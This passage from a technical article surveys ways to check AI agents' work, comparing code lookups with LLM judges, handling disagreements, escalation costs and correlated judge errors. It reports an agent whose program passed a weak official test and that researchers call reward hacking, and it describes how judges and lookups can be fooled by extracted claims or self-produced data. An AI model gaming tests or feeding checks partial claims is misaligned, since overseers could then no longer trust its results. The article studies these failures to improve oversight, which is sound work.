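| Sonnet 4.6, optional lookup | 198 | 4,224 | 4% |
| Sonnet 4.6, cascade | 198 | 363 | 35% |
| GPT-5.1, optional lookup | 196 | 4,606 | 4% |
| GPT-5.1, automatic lookup | 169 | 1,411 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1, cascade | 195 | 382 | 34% |

With Sonnet 4.6, the cascade and the optional lookup catch the same number of faulty references, but the optional lookup raises 3,861 more false alarms. If a person needs five minutes to check each flag, checking them all takes about 47 hours with the cascade and about 369 hours with the optional lookup.

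The formula from the first section can also take the form of odds. With *b* for the base rate, *r* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-fail rate, the ratio of correct flags to false alarms is

*b* / (1 − *b*) × *r* / *f*.

The developer controls only the second factor, *r*/*f*, which is 2.3 for Sonnet 4.6 with the optional lookup and 26.8 for the cascade. The first factor depends on the people who write the papers. It affects how useful each arrangement is but not which one is best by this measure.

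The 2 percent in this example is uncertain. Kim and colleagues cite an audit that found fabricated citations in 53 of 4,841 accepted papers at a large conference, but the rate per reference is lower and can't be calculated from the rate per paper. If only 50 of the 10,000 references were faulty, 12 percent of the cascade's flags would be correct. A flag from even the best arrangement would then justify having a person check the reference, but not accusing an author. The ICLR 2026 conference ran an automated reference checker, rejected papers with confirmed fabrications, and reported a significant rate of false alarms.

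A high detection rate may be worth more false alarms where a missed error does great harm and people review every flag anyway. In this comparison, though, the optional lookup improves detection only slightly, if at all.

### Should code come first wherever it can?

These results seem to support the popular advice to use a deterministic check (ordinary code that always gives the same output for the same input) wherever one exists, and to ask a model only about the rest. The advice depends on several premises, and some have stronger evidence than others.

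One advantage of code is that it is repeatable, so developers can trace and fix its mistakes, though a lookup can still give a new answer when somebody updates the database. But a repeatable check can be wrong every time. Afoud and Wu (2026) point out in *VReAct* that a deterministic check passes any work that is wrong in a way its rule does not express.

Another premise is that code is more accurate than a model on questions both can answer, but this depends on how well the rule is written and whether the source covers the cases at hand. In the HALLMARK comparison, the lookup tool wrongly flagged 5.1 percent of good references, while Sonnet 4.6 without tools wrongly flagged 16.1 percent in the later, September run. But Sonnet 4.6 also caught 91.6 percent of the faulty references, compared with 82.0 percent for the lookup tool. In the test of voice agents described earlier, code and a model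 made about the same number of mistakes.

Code is also usually cheap to run. Kim and colleagues estimate that Sonnet 4.6 with the optional lookup costs about 1.3 cents per reference, while bibtex-updater costs a fraction of a cent. Writing and maintaining the code is not necessarily cheap, as the faulty checkers in OpenComputer showed.

Afoud and Wu tried to measure how much the code checks contribute. Their agents, built on a small 8-billion-parameter model, had to answer questions that required four connected facts from 20 paragraphs. Code first checked each answer for problems such as being empty or of the wrong type. In one version, a judge then examined only the answers that passed. This is a split with a fixed order, since an answer has to pass both checks, whereas in Kim and colleagues' cascade a pass from the lookup is final.

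Without any checks, the agents answered none of ten questions and kept working until they hit a limit. With code checks and no judge, the agent answered eight correctly and declined to answer the other two. Across all versions, eight of the code's 24 rejections led to a corrected answer, as did one of the judges' three rejections.

The code therefore produced eight of the nine corrections at no extra cost per check, but this is weak evidence about judges. Only seven of the 47 runs included judges, and those judges checked only what the code had let through. For both kinds of check, one rejection in three led to a correction. The judge was the same small model that had written the answers, and the agents never gave a confident wrong answer, the kind of error a judge is meant to catch. The pilot also cannot prove that the code checks caused the agent's improvement, because the checked versions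 had other controls. One of these refused to repeat an identical tool call, which alone may have stopped the endless loops.

In exploratory runs with larger models, agents gave fluent but unsupported answers, and the judge rejected some that had passed every code check. Afoud and Wu conclude that code checks should always run and that judges should run where such answers are likely. They also suggest using judges to improve the code checks. The only correction that came from a judge concerned an agent that submitted a placeholder instead of an answer. Seven code checks had missed the placeholder, and three more lines of code were enough to catch it.

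### When nobody can write the lookup in advance

The advice also depends on someone being able to divide the work into parts that code can settle and parts that it cannot. At the refund desk, this is easy for the amount, but it is harder for faults in how the parts fit together. In one of Afoud and Wu's runs, the agent had to identify an Italian navigator in several steps. The second step produced the wrong person, and the third returned James Cook, who was not Italian. Every intermediate answer passed the code checks because it was of the expected type and appeared in a retrieved paragraph, but none of the checks tested whether the steps were consistent with each other. A refund could fail in the same way if the amount and the letter are both in order but the customer has already accepted a voucher for the flight.

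A judge with tools does not need a complete list of checks in advance, because it can choose a test after seeing the work. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea on judges that pick the better of two answers. A model first decides which tools suit the answers. The available tools search the web for facts, run code, and run code to check calculations. The software then runs the chosen tools and adds their results to the prompt for the final verdict. If no tool seems useful, an ordinary judge decides. The lookup is therefore optional until the model chooses a tool, after which it runs automatically.

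The gains were largest on difficult programming problems. A judge based on GPT-4o preferred the correct program in 38 percent of cases without tools, which is worse than guessing, and in 72 percent with them. The judges may have favoured the wrong programs because these came from GPT-4 and were close to their own style. Running the programs gave the judge evidence that did not depend on style.

On long factual answers, adding tools raised the accuracy of a GPT-4o judge with simple instructions from 63 to 81 percent. But more elaborate instructions alone raised it to 78 percent, and adding tools to those instructions raised it only two more points. A developer who tests tools with a carelessly written prompt will therefore overestimate how much the tools help.

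Tools did not always help. They helped on one set of mathematics problems, but on a set of hard arithmetic problems the judge with elaborate instructions did better without them. On simple programming tasks, where judges were already right more than 97 percent of the time, tools lowered accuracy by up to 9 points. Findeis and colleagues inspected 30 failures and found that the model had chosen the wrong tool in nine, for example by checking facts when the better answer was the one that refused an unsafe request. In 18 of the 30, the judge was wrong both with and without tools. The study used models from the GPT-4 generation, and newer judges may choose tools better.

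These results do not contradict those of Kim and colleagues, because the tasks differ. A reference has a fixed set of fields, and the databases to search are known beforehand. A new program has no record to match, so someone has to decide what to test. The advice to put code first holds best where a developer can name the source, the field and the rule for a missing record in advance. Where the right test depends on the work being checked, a judge with tools may do better than a fixed check, but the developer should still specify what the judge may conclude from a search that finds nothing.

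### Withholding an answer is not correcting it

In any arrangement, a check by itself only separates outputs to accept from outputs to withhold. InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* compared six ways of making a model's output more reliable. Voting among several outputs and asking the model to correct itself only withheld doubtful records, without recovering accuracy. The article recommends replacing generated text with deterministic lookups where possible, and tracking both accuracy and yield (how much usable output remains). It also advises developers to fix the data extraction step before adding more checks, since a check cannot supply a value that extraction missed.

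The hypothetical example of 1,000 refunds in the first section shows the difference between accuracy and yield. The check raised the share of correct refunds from 90 to 98 percent, but 90 fewer customers received money they were owed. Those 90 get their refunds only if the agent tries again or an employee takes up the case.

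## What to do when the two checks disagree

When the two checks disagree, someone has to find out what they disagree about before deciding which to follow. Suppose the booking record confirms every figure in a refund proposal, but the judge rejects the proposal. The judge may have rejected something the record does not cover, or the record may be out of date. Always following the lookup would be simple and would prevent a confident message from swaying the decision, but it could miss either problem.

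### Sorting the disagreement

| Kind of disagreement | Refund example | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| The checks answered different questions | The lookup confirms that the customer paid 390 euros. The judge finds that the doctor's letter does not show that she was unable to travel. | Keep both verdicts. The refund needs both conditions, so it does not go ahead. |
| The checks differ on one fact | The booking record gives 12 June as the flight date. The judge took "21 June" from the customer's email and decided that the letter does not cover that day. | Confirm that the record belongs to this flight, then run the judge again with the date from the record. |
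| Two records conflict | The booking database shows a payment of 390 euros, and the payment processor shows 420. | Find out what each amount covers. The extra 30 euros may be a seat fee with its own refund rule. If nobody can explain the gap, send the case to the accounts department. |
| The criterion is ambiguous | The policy allows refunds "within 24 hours of booking". The customer reserved the flight 26 hours ago and paid 20 hours ago. The lookup counts from the reservation and the judge from the payment. | Ask whoever owns the policy which time counts, and rewrite the clause so that the lookup can apply it to later cases. |
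| The lookup returned nothing | The judge accepts the letter, but the medical register has no doctor of that name. | Treat the lookup as "not established". Check the spelling and the register's coverage, then try another register or ask the customer. |

Reporting the exact condition each check tested, instead of only pass or fail, can prevent many apparent disagreements. For example, if one check finds "amount correct" and the other finds "illness not shown", both can be right, but the results would seem to conflict if they were reported only as "pass" and "fail".

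Records often conflict, even where people expect clean data. *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) compared websites that publish flight times and stock prices and found many inconsistencies. Some of the sources had quite low accuracy.

### When the authoritative source should win

When the two checks actually disagree on a fact, the usual advice is to follow the authoritative source. That can be wrong if the checker chose the wrong source, opened the wrong record or got outdated data, if the record doesn't show whether the criterion was met, or if the result was altered before it reached the final verdict.

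An official source can be the wrong one for the question. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims case decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a customer had booked a flight after his grandmother died. The airline's chatbot suggested that he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards, which the airline did not allow. A checker that compared the chatbot's answer with the airline's policy page would have rejected the refund, but the tribunal ordered the airline to pay the difference in fares. According to CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*, the tribunal held that the airline had not explained why its policy page was "inherently more trustworthy" than its chatbot. The page could establish the airline's policy, but not what the airline owed a customer it had misinformed.

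A lookup can also return the wrong record even when it searches the right database. Suppose Ms Keller and her husband share an email address. The agent proposes to refund her 390 euros, but a lookup by email finds her husband's booking for 420. The lookup reports a contradiction, while a judge that reads her receipt rightly accepts the amount.

Out-of-date data can mislead in the same way. If the checker uses this morning's copy of the flight schedule and the airline cancels the flight at noon, the lookup will still show the flight as running. A judge that reads the airline's cancellation notice will correctly disagree, and a new query to the live schedule would confirm the cancellation.

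The fourth condition, that both checks answer the same question, is easy to overlook. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu et al., 2026) studied it in mathematics using Lean, a language in which a small trusted program called the kernel checks every proof. The kernel can establish that a formal statement is true or false, but not that it means the same as the textbook exercise it came from. The study searched 1,527 formal statements for counterexamples and contradictory assumptions, and asked a language model whether each one matched its informal version.

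The search found evidence against 47 statements. The judge agreed on 40 of them, and the dataset's labels matched the search result on five of the other seven. The last two were versions of one exercise and were labelled faithful, although both are false as written because they fail for *n* = 0. A reader who assumes that *n* starts at 1 might still say that they express the exercise. The search found only about 5 percent of the unfaithful statements, because most of them were true and consistent but about the wrong thing, so it could correct the judge in a few cases but not replace it.

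Finally, software can lose part of a correct record on the way to the verdict. Im traced two runs in which a language model acting as a gate rejected valid changes to shop orders. The gate read a shortened conversation, with each message cut off after 800 characters. In one run, the order was still pending, so the agent was allowed to change it, but the status came at character 950 of the tool result. The gate rejected the change five times, mostly because the text it read didn't confirm the status, and the run ended without the change. In the other run, the shortened conversation was still too long, so the software kept only the last eight messages and dropped the ones in which the customer had proved their identity. The gate rejected the request three times and the agent gave up. The database was right in both runs, but a rule of trusting the evidence shown to the gate would have led to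 the same wrong refusals.

Even when these conditions usually hold, the lookup does not deserve to win every time. Suppose both checks test the same condition, which 900 of 1,000 proposed refunds meet. The lookup is wrong 2 percent of the time and the judge 15 percent, and their errors are independent. They then disagree on about 164 refunds:

| | Condition met | Condition not met |
|---|---|---|
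| Lookup passes, judge fails | 132 | 2 |
| Lookup fails, judge passes | 15 | 15 |

The lookup is right in 147 of these disagreements, or 90 percent. But when it fails a refund that the judge passes, it is right only about half the time. The lookup rarely fails a refund that meets the condition, while the judge often passes one that violates it. But nine times as many refunds meet the condition as violate it, so the two mistakes occur about equally often.

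A more accurate judge further weakens the case for trusting the lookup. If the judge's error rate falls to 3 percent, the lookup is right in only 60 percent of disagreements. Real lookups can do worse than that, as the faulty checkers in OpenComputer showed.

### How agents handle conflicting information

An agent often meets a conflict while it is still working, before any checker sees the result. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *KC-Bench*, tested how nine models respond. Their 238 tasks use a simulated user and contain three kinds of conflict:

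- **False premise (71 tasks).** The user says something untrue, such as that sushi comes from Korea, and asks for an import tariff on that basis.
- **Identity mismatch (93 tasks).** A shop customer gives an email address that matches a record and a name that does not.
- **Expired record (74 tasks).** A personal assistant finds a current and an expired contact record, and the user asks for the expired one.

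To succeed, an agent had to point out the conflict without revealing or changing protected data. A language model scored the runs, and people checked its verdicts. The table shows the success rates after this check, in percent.

| Model | False premise | Identity mismatch | Expired record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 41 | 51 | 62 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7 | 51 | 80 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45 | 73 | 57 |
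| GLM-4.5-Air | 38 | 46 | 34 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8 | 12 | 23 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 51 | 19 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 18 | 65 | 70 |
| GLM-5.2 | 54 | 62 | 66 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 68 | 38 | 67 |

No model handled all three kinds well, and success with one kind was a poor predictor of success with the others. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, scored best on expired records and worst on false premises. Lyu and colleagues ran each task only once and did not test the strongest models of late 2026, so the results show a weakness in the tested models rather than a limit on what models can do.

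Agents overlooked the identity mismatches about as often when the name and the email address had nothing in common as when they looked alike, and they were no better at catching them when handling a single simple request than when handling three at once. Ordinary code can compare two names without this problem, so Lyu and colleagues recommend putting identity and permission checks in the software behind the tool, where they run whether or not the agent notices anything.

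Some agents noticed a conflict but then gave in to the user. In one task, the database marked a phone number as not in use. Models such as GPT-5.1 at first treated it as expired but used it after the user insisted. In tasks about the birthplaces of historical figures, agents began to reason correctly only when the user sounded less sure. At the refund desk, a customer who insists that she booked yesterday evening might persuade an agent to ignore the 26 hours shown in the booking record.

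In other experiments, models had the opposite fault and trusted a tool too much. Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026), in *MemToC*, asked models 542 factual questions without tools, then asked again with a tool result that was either right or wrong. When their own answer was right and the tool's was wrong, four small instruction-tuned models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, kept their answer in only 6.5 to 17.1 percent of cases. They followed a correct result in 86.0 to 93.1 percent of cases. When their own answer and the tool's were both wrong, they repeated the tool's answer about four times in five. Two people read 120 of the responses to wrong results and found none that mentioned the disagreement.

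Telling models to be sceptical had side effects. When a prompt asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to decide which source was more likely to be correct, the share of correct answers it kept rose by 32 percentage points. But it also followed correct tool results 9 points less often and was much less likely to decline to answer when the tool reported an error.

Larger models may not be more critical of tools. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) gave agents a separate prediction program for classifying documents. A model with 1.5 billion parameters agreed with the program 60 percent of the time, while one with 7 billion agreed 98 percent of the time. Varlamov and colleagues also tried a model with 70 billion parameters, which kept its correct answer in 21 percent of cases, only slightly more often than the small ones. Models also follow more recent evidence more consistently than evidence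 described as more reliable, according to *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026).

*AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents recognise when not to act, sensibly requires an agent to tell the user that the sources disagree instead of silently choosing one. Judges often fall short of this standard too. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave four judges 150 claims that a fact-checking dataset labels as having conflicting evidence. The prompt explained when to answer "conflicting" and gave three examples, but the judges still declared the claim supported or refuted in 21 to 48 percent of cases. An earlier panel of three judges read evidence on both sides of the claim that face masks cause hypoxia and called it refuted, with an average confidence of 0.96. Searching for more evidence cannot correct this mistake, because the judges already had evidence on both sides.

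Asking the judge a separate question can reveal some of these conflicts. When Xu asked in a new conversation whether the evidence was materially two-sided, two of the judges recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the claims they had got wrong, and reported a conflict in fewer than 12 percent of the claims they had correctly called supported or refuted. A refund desk could ask the judge this question before asking for a verdict, and use code to compare names, dates and amounts.

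### Agent-as-a-Verifier: rules for what evidence may settle

The system in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* limits the judge's freedom further by deciding in advance what kind of evidence can settle each question. It works through a finished run in five steps:

1. **Claims.** A language model reads the task, the trace and the agent's answer, and lists the claims on which the work depends. It also records which claims rely on which others. It does this before any check runs, so the results cannot influence what the system checks.
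2. **Obligations.** A second model turns each claim into obligations, meaning conditions that a check can test. It writes the obligations for the final outcome from the task and the starting conditions alone, so that the agent's own account cannot lower the standard. A third model then looks for gaps, such as wrong work that would meet every obligation, and for obligations that would reject correct work.
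3. **Required evidence.** Each obligation specifies whether evidence from the trace is enough or whether a check must examine the files and programs that the agent left behind. A line in the trace cannot settle an obligation of the second kind.
4. **Checks.** One model proposes a test, another runs it, and a third reviews whether the test was suitable and ran correctly. A negative result counts as a refutation only if it is conclusive, for instance because the test found a concrete counterexample.
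5. **Verdict.** Ordinary code combines the results. No language model can award a pass by itself.

The final outcome receives one of five verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Verified | Conclusive evidence shows that the work meets every obligation |
| Supported | The work meets every obligation, but some of the evidence is limited |
| Partial | Every check that ran succeeded, but at least one could not run |
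| Unverified | A check broke off without a usable result, or all the evidence comes from the trace |
| Refuted | Conclusive evidence shows that the work violates a mandatory obligation |

For the claims along the way, the system applies a weakest-link rule:

status of a claim = the lowest of its own status and the statuses of the claims it relies on.

Even a well-supported claim counts as unverified if it relies on an unverified one. This rule does not apply to the final outcome, because an agent can reach a correct result through a faulty argument.

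Under these rules, a booking record that shows 390 euros would refute a refund customer's claim that she paid 420. If the language model rated her doctor's letter as unconvincing, her claim that she was too ill to fly would be left unverified rather than refuted, because another reader could reasonably disagree with the rating. A person would then have to follow up the claim.

#### Results and mistakes

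In one test, the system had to pick a successful run from five attempts at the same task. The choice mattered for only 36 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, because in the rest the attempts all succeeded or all failed. The system picked correctly in 30 of the 36, compared with 24 for a competing method that used the same language model to score the trace. The competing method's best published version, which uses a different model, picked correctly in about 28.

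The comparison may favor the new system. A method gets credit if any of its top-ranked attempts succeeded, and a system with only five possible verdicts can easily tie several attempts for first place. The competing method's numerical scores seldom tie, although they were often very close.

The system's six misses had three causes. In two tasks, it verified a failed attempt by comparing it with data the agent itself had produced. In two others, it refuted the only successful attempt because it read a clause too literally. In the last two, it could not run the decisive checks, one of which needed an image-processing model that was not available.

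The first cause is that the verifier does not use an independent source. In one task, an agent had to rank documents by similarity to a query and save the fifth, but its ranking was wrong. The verifier compared the saved document with the agent's own ranking, found that they matched, and marked the work as verified. A stronger model used as the verifier reported only that the file matched the ranking in the trace, and returned "partial". But both models marked another failed attempt as verified after checking it against a database that the agent had repaired.

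Over-literal reading also persisted after the change of model. One task named three software libraries that a program could use. Both models rejected a correct program because it also imported "sys", a standard part of Python. Requiring conclusive evidence cannot prevent this error, because the import was there and the mistake was treating it as a violation.

The stronger model did correct an error about missing evidence. In one trace, a fault had caused a list of files to appear where the output should have shown a library's version number. The weaker model took the missing number as proof that the agent had used the wrong version. The stronger model treated the absence as inconclusive and found other evidence that the version was right.

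An agent needed about three minutes for each attempt, while verification took tens of minutes. The system can also check claims while the agent works, which makes a run take about ten times as long. With these checks, the same agent solved 73 of 87 command-line tasks instead of 63, 45 of 50 security tasks instead of 37, and 11 of 12 mathematics problems instead of 8. The researchers did not test how much the agent would have gained from the same extra computing time without the verifier.

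#### When the official test is wrong

In one case, the verifier disagreed with the benchmark's official test and was right. The task was to write a fast program that finds the largest eigenvalue λ of a small matrix *A*, together with its eigenvector *v*. These have to satisfy

*Av* = λ*v*

up to a small rounding tolerance. For a matrix with two rows, whose top row is (*a*, *b*), the agent's program computed the eigenvector as (*b*, λ − *a*). This is correct in exact arithmetic. But computers store only about 16 significant digits, and if λ and *a* are huge and nearly equal, the computer stores them as the same number. Their difference becomes zero and the program returns a wrong vector.

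The verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one where this happens. When *a* was about −5.4 × 10²³, the second entry of *Av* came out as 0.53 and the second entry of λ*v* as 0. NumPy, the standard library that the program had to beat on speed, passed the same check on that matrix. The official test missed the fault because its correctness checks used only one ordinary random matrix of each size. Its speed test used many more matrices but did not check the answers.

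The researchers describe the program as reward hacking, meaning that it exploits the test instead of doing the task. The evidence is mixed. The agent's own stress test had shown a failure of this kind and the agent left the code unchanged, but the formula is a natural one and fails only with extreme numbers. Either way, the official test showed only that the program worked on the matrices it tried, while the task required it to work on all of them.

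### When to proceed, refuse or ask a person

Some disagreements remain after the checker has corrected the queries and clarified the criteria. The company can then pay, refuse or ask an employee, and the best choice depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose a wrong refund costs 400 euros, a wrong refusal costs 100 euros in complaints and lost business, and a review costs 15 euros. Let *p* be the probability that the customer is entitled to the refund. The expected costs are

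- pay: 400 × (1 − *p*)
- refuse: 100 × *p*
- ask: 15, if the employee always decides correctly.

Paying is cheaper than asking if 400 × (1 − *p*) < 15, which means *p* is above 96.25 percent. Refusing is cheaper than asking if 100 × *p* < 15, which means *p* is below 15 percent. Between these values, the company should ask.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves the first of these results for an agent that can only act or ask. The threshold with the lowest average cost is one minus the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. The range in which asking pays depends on all three costs. If a wrong refusal cost 300 euros instead of 100, for example because the customer is stranded abroad, the company should refuse only below 5 percent. With the original costs, paying and refusing each cost 80 euros on average at *p* = 80 percent, so a review that cost more than 80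 euros would never be worthwhile.

The rule applies to the disagreements in the earlier example if the disputed condition is the only one left to settle. When the lookup passes a refund and the judge fails it, the customer is entitled to the money in 132 of 134 cases, or about 99 percent, so the company should pay. When the lookup fails it and the judge passes it, the customer is entitled to the money in about 51 percent of cases, so the company should ask. Always following the lookup would be right in the first situation, but in the second it would wrongly refuse about half the customers.

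The 1,000 invented refunds in the first section lead to a similar conclusion about a single check. Of the refunds that passed, 98 percent were right, so the company can pay them. Of those that failed, 44 percent were right, far above the 15 percent below which refusing makes sense. The company should therefore review the failures as well as the abstentions. This would cost 6,000 euros for 15 wrong refunds plus 2,625 euros for 175 reviews, or 8,625 euros in total. Refusing every failed refund automatically and reviewing only the abstentions would cost 12,780 euros, and reviewing all 1,000 refunds would cost 15,000.

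Reviewers make mistakes too. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) considers a junior model that can hand a task to a more reliable senior one. Once the junior model has finished its work, it should hand over if its probability of being right is below

*q* − (cost of handing over / cost of an error),

where *q* is the probability that the senior model is right. A less reliable reviewer lowers the threshold, because asking brings less benefit. The same reasoning narrows the middle range at the refund desk from both sides. If the employee decides wrongly in 5 percent of cases of either kind, the company should pay above about 95 percent and refuse below about 30 percent.

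The arithmetic is easy once *p* is known, but a model's own confidence is a poor substitute for *p*. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations and approving loans. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66 percent of the 304 combinations of model and situation. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80 percent and a true accuracy of 78 percent, but it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 points in some situations and overestimated it by up to 27 in others.

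The models also differed in how much risk they accepted. The researchers told each model how accurate a prediction was likely to be and measured the accuracy at which it asked for help half the time. This threshold ranged from 53 percent for GPT-5-mini to more than 100 percent for two models. According to the fitted trend, those two would ask for help more than half the time even when a prediction was certain to be right. Neither a model's size nor its developer predicted its threshold.

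Stating the costs in the prompt helped some models, especially when they also reasoned before deciding. With stated costs and reasoning, GPT-5-mini made the lower-cost choice in 87.1 percent of cases, up from 64.7 percent. A small model trained to write out the calculation made the right choice almost every time. But when the prompt no longer stated the accuracy, the model made up a figure, and its success rate fell to about 84 percent.

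A company should therefore estimate *p* from its own past cases. For each combination of results, such as "lookup fails, judge passes", employees can investigate a sample of cases and determine what share of the customers were entitled to a refund. Ordinary code can then compare that share with the two thresholds. The sample has to include refunds the company paid without review, since otherwise nobody would discover the false passes among them.

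## Whether several passed checks are stronger evidence than one

Multiplying the error rates of several checks is valid only if the checks err independently. Suppose each check passes 15 percent of wrong refunds. If their errors are independent, about 2 percent of wrong refunds will pass two checks, and about 0.3 percent will pass three. If the checks tend to miss the same wrong refunds, more will get through, so adding judges won't necessarily make an agent trustworthy.

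The multiplication works only if the checks are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether a refund is right or wrong, one check's verdict gives us no further information about the other's. Two good checks will agree on most refunds because both tend to pass the right ones and fail the wrong ones. That agreement is harmless, but it is a problem if both checks tend to pass the same wrong refunds.

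### Multiplying the odds

Of the 1,000 invented refunds in the first section, 900 were right and 100 wrong, so the odds that a refund was right were 9 to 1. The check passed 810 of the right refunds and 15 of the wrong ones, which raised the odds to 54 to 1. A pass therefore multiplied the odds by 6, which is the check's pass rate for right refunds (90 percent) divided by its pass rate for wrong ones (15 percent). If *k* conditionally independent checks all pass the work, then

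odds after = odds before × (*t*₁ / *w*₁) × … × (*t*ₖ / *w*ₖ),

where *t* is the share of right work that a check passes and *w* is its false-pass rate. A second independent check with the same rates would raise the odds to 324 to 1, and a third to 1,944 to 1.

Aksu (2026) proves a general version of this result in *Odds Law*. With independent checks of equal quality, each tenfold cut in the error rate takes about the same number of extra checks. A check that passes correct and incorrect work equally often adds no evidence, however many times it runs.

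Now suppose the second judge resembles the first. It still passes 729 of the 810 right refunds that remain, but it also passes 10 of the 15 wrong ones. The odds that a refund is right rise only to about 73 to 1, so the second pass multiplies them by 1.35 instead of 6.

All this applies to work that has to pass every check. In the cascade that Kim and colleagues tested on HALLMARK, a reference that passed the lookup was accepted without further checks, so most accepted references had passed only one.

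### Why surviving errors tend to survive again

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) replaces the independence assumption with the more realistic assumption that each wrong answer has its own probability of fooling a judge.

Suppose a judge checks 100 wrong refunds, of which 75 are obvious errors and 25 are subtle. It passes each obvious error with a probability of 10 percent and each subtle one with a probability of 90 percent, so it passes 30 percent on average. After the first check, about 7.5 obvious and 22.5 subtle errors remain. Because three quarters of these are subtle, the second check passes 70 percent of them. The third check passes 87 percent of those that remain. About 18 wrong refunds pass all three checks, but fewer than three would if each check passed 30 percent independently of the others.

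Each check removes the errors that are easy to catch, so the errors left for the next check are harder to catch. This happens even if the judge doesn't remember its earlier verdicts.

If *a* is the probability that a particular wrong answer fools the judge, and the judge never rejects right answers, the odds after *k* passes are

odds before / average of *a*ᵏ.

The independence formula uses the *k*-th power of the average instead, which is smaller whenever wrong answers differ in how hard they are to catch. Han measures this variation with *ρ*, the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer. It ranges from 0, when all wrong answers are equally hard to catch, to 1, when each one either always passes or never does.

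The table shows Han's results for a case where half the answers are wrong at the start, the judge passes 30 percent of wrong answers on average, and *ρ* = 0.3. Reliability is the share of accepted answers that are right. The last column follows from Han's formula.

| Checks passed | Reliability if independent | Reliability in Han's model | Share of remaining errors that the latest check passes |
|---|---|---|---|
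| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 30% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% | 51% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% | 62% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 74% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% | 86% |

Extra checks still help in this model, but much less than they would if they were independent. After five checks, 4.7 percent of accepted answers are wrong, about 20 times the share expected with independent checks.

These numbers come from a model, and Han tested the method only on simulated data. The model also treats the checks as interchangeable. This assumption fits one judge run several times, or a group of similar judges, better than a judge combined with a lookup.

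### The ceiling on reliability

Some errors may fool every judge every time. Suppose an agent produces 500 right and 500 wrong answers, and 5 percent of the wrong ones, or 25, are invisible in this way. Even if the judges pass every right answer and catch all the other errors, they will accept 500 right answers and 25 wrong ones. Reliability then cannot exceed 500/525, or 95.2 percent. In general, the ceiling is

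*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*h*),

where *p* is the share of answers that are right before any check and *h* is the share of errors that no judge can see.

Adding a lookup that passes every right answer but only a fifth of the 25 invisible errors would leave five wrong answers and raise the ceiling to 500/505, or 99.0 percent. Adding more judges with the same blind spot could not do this, however many there were. At the refund desk, where 90 percent of proposals are right before any checks, the same lookup would raise the ceiling from 99.4 to 99.9 percent.

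Adding a lookup raises the limit on how strong the evidence from several passed checks can be only if the lookup can catch some of the errors that the other checks can't. It could catch wrong amounts, but not misread doctors' letters. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) examined 62 errors on claims for which evidence was available. In 56 of them, the judge had the complete evidence and still reached the wrong verdict, so a better search would not have helped.

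A company can easily estimate *ρ* by running its judge at least twice on each of a sample of wrong answers. The ceiling is harder to estimate. Han simulated one case in which a tenth of the errors always fooled the judge and another in which that tenth fooled it 97 percent of the time. The ceilings were 91 and 100 percent, but the two cases looked nearly the same with five verdicts per answer and could be told apart only with 50.

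The sample has to come from the agent the company uses. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), three of four judges accepted failed conversations by a Claude agent 17 to 23 percentage points more often than those by a GPT-4o agent on the same tasks. A false-pass rate measured on an old agent may therefore be too low for its successor.

### When a lookup is not independent

A lookup uses a source that the agent did not write, but the agent may still influence what the lookup compares. Yin (2026) argues in *Grading the Graders* that an outside check counts as independent only if its errors are uncorrelated with those of the system it checks.

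A check can miss an error if the wrong claim is extracted for it. Suppose the agent orders a payment of 420 euros but submits the claim "the customer paid 390 euros" for checking. The lookup confirms the claim, and the wrong payment goes through. Yin describes a similar failure in mathematics. An algebra program gave the right verdict in all 42 of its own tests, but a language model decided what to submit to it. For a problem whose solutions were 0 and 2, the model submitted only 2. The program confirmed that 2 was a solution but could not detect that 0 was missing. In *CAAFC* (2026), a fact-checking system, mistakes in splitting a text into claims also carry through to the verdict.

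A lookup can also pass because it checks the same wrong record the agent used. If the agent opens the wrong booking, reads a price of 420 euros and passes that booking's reservation number to the lookup, the lookup will find 420 euros too, repeating the agent's mistake.

A summary can mislead every judge that reads it. In the test by Jeffries, three models from different companies all accepted the same 30 false answers. Using different companies' models did not help because they all read the same incomplete tool output. In a follow-up, Jeffries had two models judge the same 46 false answers written by agents. When asked whether the tool output supported the answer, they accepted 96 percent. Adding the missing facts lowered this to 61 percent. Asking instead whether the answer was correct, without adding the facts, did not help. With both changes, the models accepted none.

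Software tests can have the same weakness. Running a program gives an objective result, but a language model may have written both the program and the test's expected answers. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models write tests for faulty programs. Tests written after the faulty code found about 14 percent of the faults, compared with 25 percent for tests written before any code. Both rates are low partly because the researchers left out faults that were easy to expose.

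At the refund desk, ordinary code should therefore take the amount from the payment order and the reservation number from the customer's account, and give the judge the database fields unedited. That way, the agent's misreadings can't affect the comparison.

### How often models share errors

Choosing a judge from a different company seems an easy way to make checks independent. Most of the evidence is discouraging.

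*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

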